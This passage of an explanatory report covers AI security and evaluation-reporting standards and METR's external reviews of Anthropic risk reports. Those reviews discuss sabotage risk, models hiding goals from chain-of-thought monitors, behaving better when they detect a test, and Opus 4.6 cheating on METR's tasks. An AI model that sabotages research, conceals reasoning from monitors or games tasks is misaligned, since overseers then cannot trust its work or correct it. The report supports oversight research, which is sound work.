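The web edition, updated on 4 June 2026, is still labelled version 0.1, and its *About* page does not list the changes. In July, Thiergart presented the standard at a NIST workshop on data-centre security, in the same session as a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from CAISI. Luis Cosio, another author, presented AI705, an overlay on the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. Version 0.1 had noted that SL5 might need such an overlay, so AI705 is progress on a gap the authors themselves had identified. The agenda lists the speakers and their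 subjects, but not the audience's questions or objections.

Little detailed criticism of version 0.1 has been published. This may be partly because few people know enough about both AI training and state espionage to write it, and many of those who do had already joined the task force.

### What the acknowledgements say about adoption

The acknowledgements name 19 people, including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. They also list three other Anthropic employees and the former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but they describe nobody as a current Google employee.

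The list includes only contributors who wished to be named, and the authors say it is not yet final. A missing name therefore doesn't show that someone stayed away or disagreed. The authors also don't say which track each person belonged to or what they contributed.

According to the authors, being listed "does not necessarily represent their personal views or endorsement of all the contents". Stuckey may support almost everything in the standard, or he may have argued against the rule on links between sites and lost. The statement does not mention employers, and a deputy security chief's help with a draft does not mean Anthropic has decided to spend money on new buildings and chips.

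Senior security staff at both companies probably thought the work was worth some of their time and did not mind being publicly associated with it. The authors also had access to people who know how AI companies operate, so they are less likely to have overlooked an obvious practical problem. But this does not show that either company has adopted the standard, plans to adopt it, or agrees that the controls are feasible.

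Anthropic's public statements suggest caution. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In February 2026, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 authors also think government help may be necessary, so an Anthropic employee could contribute to the standard without contradicting the company's position.

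AI companies use some similar measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic lets only approved software run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network, although not with the hardware controls that RAND's level 4 requires. Anthropic described these measures in February, before version 0.1 came out, so they are not evidence that it adopted the standard. Better evidence of adoption would be a safety framework that commits the company to the SL5 controls by a set date, or a contract that requires a chip supplier to build in the security features.

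No company could show that it had reached SL5 by following version 0.1 alone, because that version leaves many necessary controls for later versions. Even a claim to meet the building requirements would need care, because government secure rooms need official accreditation, but version 0.1 lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities. One of the standard's open questions is whether this arrangement "provides meaningful security assurance".

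## STREAM: a reporting standard tested on published model reports

Anyone can check STREAM against documents that AI companies have already published, whereas nobody can yet check the SL5 standard against a finished data centre. Companies usually release a model report, or system card, with each new model, giving the results of its safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological misuse, such as whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include researchers from GovAI, Stanford University, METR (which tests AI models) and SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation that wrote some of the benchmarks the companies use).

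### What a report should disclose

Version 1 covers benchmarks only, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | What the testers did to get the model's best performance |
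| Model performance | 3 | How many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

The criteria do not all apply at once. Three are for tests that people mark, and three are for tests that another AI model marks. Another three apply if the company compared the model with human experts, and two apply if it did not. A benchmark therefore normally has to meet at most 23 criteria, and a multiple-choice test with no human comparison has to meet 19.

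Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the number of runs gets nothing. The information has to be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere.

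Companies may withhold details that would help an attacker. They still earn the points for those details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could use a badly designed benchmark, describe it completely and get full marks. Some criteria give full credit for explaining why something was not done, so a company that never compared its automated marker with human experts can satisfy that criterion by admitting it and giving a brief reason. This makes sense for a reporting standard, because a reader who knows that nobody checked the marker can trust the score less. But someone who looks only at a chart of the grades could take a high grade to mean that the test was rigorous.

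### How a missing detail can change the conclusion

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the model a score of 59 per cent, the same as the earlier o1, on a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models, and a reader of OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

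Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to argue that developers should explain how their version of a test differs from the standard one. The argument is good but a little harsh on OpenAI, which had stated the format it used and released the o3 report before SecureBio published its recommended method.

STREAM would also have helped with the hypothetical developer whose model scored low because it refused 60 of 200 questions. Under the safeguards criterion, a company should state which safeguards were active during the test and, where relevant, how much refusals affected the result. An outsider could then have raised the problem without seeing the logs.

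Other details help readers judge how much a score means. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. Knowing the number of questions, a reader can work out that a score of 60 per cent would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 8.5 percentage points, if the questions are like a random sample of those Anthropic might have asked. But the report included no example question, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment.

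### The 23 experts

The first draft grew out of a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti had written for analysing companies' test reports. Three lead authors expanded it separately and combined their versions. They then asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for feedback, choosing people with experience in transparency standards for AI safety, the design of chemical and biological evaluations, or research on misuse.

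McCaslin and colleagues do not publish the questions they asked the experts, but they describe some of the subjects. They asked AI companies and outside evaluators for feedback so that the standard would not create much extra work. They also asked biosecurity experts, evaluators and people familiar with the companies' testing whether any criterion would force a company to reveal hazardous or commercially secret information, and they "adapted or removed" the criteria these people flagged.

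That is a real change in response to criticism, but McCaslin and colleagues do not identify the removed criteria or say who objected to them. Removing a criterion that would help someone make a weapon is clearly sensible, but removing one because a company considers its methods proprietary is more debatable, and readers can't tell whether that happened. Publishing the removed criteria might be hazardous in a few cases, but probably not in most.

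The paper does not claim that the 23 experts approved the standard, but it also has no non-endorsement statement like the one in the SL5 standard. Its acknowledgements thank 28 people for feedback and discussions, two of whom, Chris Painter and Tom Reed, are also authors. Readers cannot match the remaining 26 names to the 23 experts, and because the paper doesn't give employers, they cannot find out which AI companies took part.

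### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and his two co-authors then compared STREAM with the model reports for o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the study measures what they already disclosed, not whether they followed the standard. These reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare.

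Two of the authors independently graded most of the benchmarks and wrote down their reasons, though only one did the first grading of the Gemini report because time was short. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finishing.

No benchmark in any report came close to meeting the whole standard. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. These counts treat partly satisfied criteria as fully satisfied, so they overstate how fully the reports met the standard.

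The results look better if one counts only the best of the three reports on each criterion. Together, the companies then at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies could improve quickly by copying one another. The Gemini report, for instance, was the only one to give confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included.

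Reed and colleagues show what human scores would have added to the Gemini report. The report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When they added human scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption, as their own standard would require.

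No report met the remaining seven criteria. The study pays most attention to three of these omissions:

- an example question from the test, with an answer
- a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model's risk

The last omission is the most serious for critics of an evaluation. If a company says its model is below a danger threshold without saying what result would have put it above, critics can't show that the company has broken its own rule. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but its report did not make clear how they would combine into a verdict. STREAM gives full credit only if the company also states whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside body.

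### Whether the study tested the standard too

One of the study's aims was to learn which parts of STREAM are hard to follow, so that the authors could improve later versions. The seven unmet criteria are ambiguous evidence about this. Companies may have neglected to report useful information, or STREAM may ask for things they cannot reasonably publish.

Neglect is the more likely reason that reports omit example questions. OpenAI had published redacted questions from an earlier biological study, so it can be done, and releasing one question does little to help future models memorise the test. The criterion on getting the best performance is harder to judge, because a full account might help attackers or competitors. Companies that weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a formula may also resist stating in advance what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues accept this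 approach as legitimate and ask only for an indicative set of results that the company could later revise.

The study gives clearer evidence about whether the standard is ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to give similar grades in most cases. They had five people score two reports using a nearly finished version of the standard, then clarified its wording. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that grading "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", and they expect reasonable observers to disagree with some of their grades.

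The paper gives no figure for how often the two graders agreed before they discussed their grades, although STREAM asks companies to give that kind of figure for human markers. High agreement would also have been weak evidence that the criteria are clear, because the study's three authors had all helped write STREAM and knew what each criterion was meant to say. It would be more informative to give the standard and one report to ten people who had never met the authors, and publish the agreement rate for each criterion. Criteria with low agreement would need rewriting.

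The authors' overlap matters less for the main finding, because anyone can check the Gemini report for human scores and the authors published the reasons for their grades. But they were unlikely to conclude that their own criteria required the wrong information. Somebody else could test the criteria by planting errors in several invented evaluations, writing two reports on each, one with a high STREAM score and one with a low score, and checking whether experts find more errors in the fuller reports. If they don't, the extra disclosure has not helped them criticize the evaluations.

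GovAI's page for *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions no version after the first. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) have since studied more broadly what companies and others disclose about AI tests. For *Evaluation Cards*, they collected about 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They doubt that forms like STREAM's will solve this, because developers have rarely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. Their own system gathers most of the information automatically. That works only for published facts, so it could not supply the missing example questions or the results that would have changed a company's mind.

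### Interviews and the Delphi method

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and gave each one a code, such as T3 or P4. When they describe a feature of their system, they list the codes of the people whose concerns it addresses. This is easy to do and protects the interviewees' identities. Readers also learn much more about the effect of consultation from these codes than from STREAM's general statement that its authors refined the text.

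Interviews and informal feedback let the drafters ask follow-up questions, but the drafters alone decide which answers matter. The Delphi method gives more of that decision to the experts. The summary of *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as an iterative, anonymous and structured way to gather expert opinion, often to reach a consensus. A panel rates each proposal, sees a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and then rates the proposal again. The organisers usually decide beforehand what level of agreement counts as consensus.

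Suppose 20 experts rate the proposal "a model report must include an example question" from 1 to 9, and it passes if at least 75 per cent give it 7 or more. In the first round, 12 experts (60 per cent) do so, three give it a middling rating and five rate it low. The organisers circulate the ratings and reasons without names. Most of the critics fear publishing something dangerous, so the organisers add "redacted where necessary" to the proposal. In the second round, 16 experts (80 per cent) give it 7 or more, and it passes. The final record shows that four experts were still unconvinced and gives their reasons.

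Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with the head of a famous laboratory. Because the ratings are published, readers can also see when a criterion passed with 80 per cent support rather than unanimously, and know that not every listed panel member endorsed it. At three minutes per criterion, rating all 28 STREAM criteria would have taken each expert 84 minutes a round.

However, *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) notes that people may drop out between rounds and that answers may drift towards the average. Dropping out can produce a false consensus. If four of the five critics in the example had left after the first round and nobody else had changed their rating, 12 of the remaining 16 would have supported the original wording. That is exactly 75 per cent, which is enough for the proposal to pass.

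A majority can also outvote the one person who knows something important. An official who has seen terrorists use published test questions might be unable to explain a low rating to the panel, but could perhaps warn the drafters in a private interview. Organisers can combine the two methods. *Appendix A* of a study by the American Foundation for the Blind describes a Delphi process that began with interviews to identify the issues, followed by two rounds of online surveys.

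Researchers have already used the Delphi method to set standards for evaluating AI. For *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which recommends how to measure the performance of software that analyses medical images, a panel that began with 30 experts from 25 institutions took part in five workshops and nine surveys before a final vote. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a similar process for judging companies' safety frameworks, with a workshop between the ratings where experts could question one another directly, though this would make them less anonymous.

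McCaslin and colleagues knew the Delphi method well. In one of their sample passages for companies to imitate, eight biosecurity experts use three Delphi rounds to decide which test scores should cause concern. But McCaslin and colleagues do not report using the method to choose STREAM's own 28 criteria, so readers can't tell which criteria had broad support among the 23 experts and which were kept because the authors favored them.

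## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's external reviews

STREAM graded companies' reports against criteria that outsiders had written. But a company writes the criteria in its own safety framework, and outsiders have a say only where the company or the law gives them one. Anthropic has let METR, which tests AI models, read confidential versions of its risk reports and publish objections to them.

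### What the frameworks commit companies to

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the passage it thinks they misread.

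Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice in the industry on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between the best-practice score and the median was widest for governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

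The scores are low partly because companies are being compared with nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their procedures. The scores also measure what companies have written down, so a company may get some credit for promising to consult critics even if it never does, and gets none for regular consultation that its framework doesn't mention.

The finding about wording depends less on the criteria used to judge the companies. Most of them used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to consider something. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments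 in later versions without a clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company was backing away from a commitment or making a sensible correction.

### Changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and for most recent versions it also publishes a copy with the edits marked. One entry in the log (Anthropic, 2026) describes a correction that readers prompted.

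Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic defined it as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. On 2 April Anthropic specified that it meant the first.

The difference is large. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might bring much less, because research also depends on how much computing they have. Anthropic doesn't name the readers who objected to the ambiguous phrase, but anyone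 can see how their objection led to the new one, which is rarely possible with NIST's drafts or the EU Code.

The log is less informative about another change. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic then reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but outsiders can't tell from a one-line reason whether Anthropic changed the threshold because the old one was wrong or because its models were about to cross it.

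### When the policy requires an outside reviewer

Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. They cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and give its view of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic estimates both the risk its models add to what competitors have already created and the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as it does. The second estimate is useful because, as Stelling and colleagues warn, companies that measure themselves only against competitors could lower their standards together.

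Anthropic writes that it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review these reports. According to GovAI, an independent third party must review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". In version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

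Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met. The second also does not cover the common practice of keeping evidence private by summarising it. A company that writes "our internal tests found no cause for concern" without including the tests has nothing to redact.

Anthropic thought its Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, was far from being able to automate research, so this rule did not require any of the METR reviews described below. Anthropic and METR carried them out as a trial. The EU Code, by comparison, makes outside evaluation the default for the riskiest models, with exceptions.

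### The pilot review of October 2025

The first of these reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that Anthropic's engineers use to write code might falsify the results of safety research or corrupt the training data for the next model. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its policy, and published it with reviews by an internal team and by METR (Anthropic, 2025).

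Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR started work on 20 August. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it lists what it received:

- the report without redactions
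- a draft of the internal team's review
- samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour
- the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model did not need stricter safeguards for autonomy

Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about an early version of Opus 4.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, as it had done with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. One was that nobody had trained the model to perform worse on dangerous tasks without this being apparent. Another was that METR knew about any unusual feature that would make the model more capable. METR followed up with questions on five subjects, including how accurate Anthropic's monitoring was and whether any employee had reported wrongdoing related to the report.

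One of these questions led Anthropic to discover a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers search it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still act on them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

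The public could not have found this error, because no published document would have revealed it. METR did not find it independently either. It asked a good question, which led Anthropic to look again and give an answer that weakened Anthropic's own case.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, who gave no sign that the answers were substantially wrong. A single interview is a weak check. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew of a false answer and would mention it, one interview would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and ten would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10). METR (2025) acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

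METR agreed that the risk was very low but still had three significant objections in its published review. It argued that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down, even if it could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It also argued that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than usual. Finally, METR thought that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model.

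An earlier draft of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version had 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had answered many of the original objections, though some of the final ones were new. METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers can compare only the totals. Anthropic released its report with these twelve objections outstanding, so its decision to publish the review did not mean it accepted them all.

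### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published a similar report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR officially began its review the next day. METR again received the unredacted text and the internal team's draft review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its draft on 25 February. Anthropic responded with a revised report on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the old and new versions.

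The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major objections to the evidence.

The first was about Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. Many of these tests put the model in artificial scenarios, some of which tempted it to misbehave. If the model could tell a scenario was artificial, its good behaviour there would reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model noticed and how much this changed its behaviour.

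METR also doubted that the tests had caught all of the model's bad behaviour. It had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had used different equipment and cheating-detection methods for the two models, so the comparison is rough. None of the cheating was close to catastrophic, but METR was concerned that other, possibly worse, misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests.

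The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately said that Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. As METR understood it at the time, all five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. METR asked for predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as that the model would fail a certain kind of long task.

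Anthropic's private answers reassured METR in some cases and made it more cautious in others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

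METR's review of the 3 March text, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had mainly considered bad goals arising in the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, although they might also arise earlier. METR had previously "mostly agreed" with Anthropic's general claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and now it agreed. The review kept the two major objections and the verdict of "uncertain" on whether the model could hide bad goals.

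METR (2026) recommends that people read the first review, because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. The second review shows what was still wrong with the report, but not what Anthropic had been prepared to publish before anyone outside had criticised it. Comparing the two is the best available way to measure what METR's criticism achieved. Publishing both also gives a company a reason to send a careful first draft, since readers can see its early mistakes even if it fixes them during the review.

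METR's objections came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4.6. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before a model's release would not have that evidence.

### Testing the redactions

A reviewer who has read the unredacted text can tell the public whether the company is hiding anything important. METR uses four tests:

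- **Scope:** what kind of information has the company removed, and how much?
- **Justification:** are its stated reasons accurate?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does any of the hidden text bear on a disagreement between the reviewer and the company?

A redaction can pass the first three tests and still be material. Suppose a company hides the number of staff who read its security alerts because an attacker could use the figure. That reason is honest and may be a good one, but if the reviewer's main objection is that too few people read the alerts, readers need to know that the hidden figure is part of the dispute.

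In one case from the pilot review, Anthropic redacted estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms, and a large increase would make it riskier to assume that the new model behaved like the old one. METR considered the information material but thought the redaction was appropriate because competitors could use it. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic added a description to the public version.

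Anthropic said that four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and thought that the stated reason for the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. It believed that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but thought that publishing all five would not have much improved the public's understanding of the risk.

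These tests apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed in private correspondence, some of which was important. For instance, Anthropic had used AI to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. A basic manual check suggested that these tasks were no worse than the rest, which largely satisfied METR. The public knows about the failures because METR included them in its review.

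### The section on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It has sections on sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. METR had already reviewed the sabotage case, and from 6 March it examined the section on automated research. It did not review the two sections on weapons.

Anthropic warns that AI could do research so quickly that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that an AI system with bad goals could gain capabilities nobody can control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, that AI research is the best early indicator for other fields, and that the overall risk was therefore very low. Most of its older tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research relied mainly on a survey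 of 16 employees.

This time Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with respondents, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the report's conclusion.

The most serious problem with the survey was its answer options. Employees were asked how likely the model was to become able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less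 than 1 per cent, or letting people write their own figure.

The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all given honest negative answers, about 17 per cent of all staff could still have disagreed, since the chance of getting 16 negative answers would then be about 5 per cent (0.83^16). METR added that employees may not be good judges of how AI affects their work, citing its own experiments with software developers.

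The questionnaire may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a level that would call for stricter safeguards. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think, from the summaries it received, that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it thought people might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form.

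METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given a negative answer. Anthropic had thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the response as negative. METR, an outside reviewer with considerable access, had repeated the mistake in its March reviews, which stated that all five changed their answers. It discovered the error only by asking for more detail in a later review.

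METR also objected to the rest of the argument, saying that Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before dangerous research in other fields, and that it had concentrated on full automation. METR argued that progress might still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

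A reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can automate research. Because of how a survey is worded, the reviewer expects a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time if the model can't automate research and 60 per cent of the time if it can. A reassuring result then lowers the chance to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.81), or about 7 per cent. Now suppose that months of uneventful public use would be 99 per cent likely if the model lacked the ability and 5 per cent likely if it had it. That evidence lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. The reviewer can now call the chance very low, almost entirely because of the public use rather than the survey.

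The distinction matters most if Anthropic uses the same kind of survey to assess a more powerful model before release, because it won't have evidence from months of public use to make up for the survey's weakness. METR said that its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

METR's grading system can hide this from a reader who looks only for critical issues. METR calls an objection "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR had outside reasons to accept the conclusion, so it rated none of its objections critical, even though it thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. It acknowledged that it might have rated some of them critical without the outside evidence.

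METR again wrote two reviews and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. The updated review allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would clarify that one employee had never directly answered the question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements employees had been asked to imagine. These changes were easy to make, but the problem with the "<50%" option remained because fixing it would require a new survey. METR (2026) promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

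### The Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, METR responded to arguments that Anthropic had written. After the pilot, METR had said that outsiders should also make their own assessments, perhaps considering different dangers. METR made such an assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might escape their developers' control.

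The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine private evidence about how they control AI agents. METR also had a researcher test Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they "had no editorial control" (METR, 2026). A company could therefore keep an embarrassing internal figure out of the public report, but not the conclusion METR drew from it.

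Companies might still approve the evidence that makes them look good and withhold the rest. METR addressed this by stating that nothing it had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the claim is specific and would be embarrassing to get wrong.

### Who starts, pays for and publishes a review

Anthropic started the reviews of its reports by sending METR the drafts. It could have chosen a gentler reviewer or none at all. It has since given some of this choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint members of the company's board. Under version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Trust can request an external review, and the reviewer needs its approval.

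This should help, because a reviewer who hopes for more work has less reason to please the team that wrote the report. But it only helps if the Trust uses its power. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and he thought it should at least request one next time. The Next Web listed an external review first among the things that would settle the questions that report raised.

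The appendices in which METR describes its dealings with Anthropic do not mention payment, and adding a sentence on it would be a simple improvement. Even without payment, METR would depend on developers for access to models and confidential documents, and a company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate next time. METR's criticism of the section on automated research is some evidence that this risk has not silenced it, though outsiders cannot know whether the criticism would otherwise have been harsher.

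The terms of publication have varied:

| Work | What companies could do before publication | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, 2025 | Check for confidential information | Made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 reviews, 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Had METR reword one minor objection |
| Automated research reviews, 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Made no redactions |
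| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Decide which private evidence METR disclosed | Withheld nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted, according to METR |

The veto is the most troubling of these powers, because a company could use it to ensure that the public sees only favorable reviews. Anthropic did not use it, and it published or permitted some severe criticism. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR describes the veto as part of a trial and wants future companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not block a review.

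## Finding errors in benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench and FrontierMath

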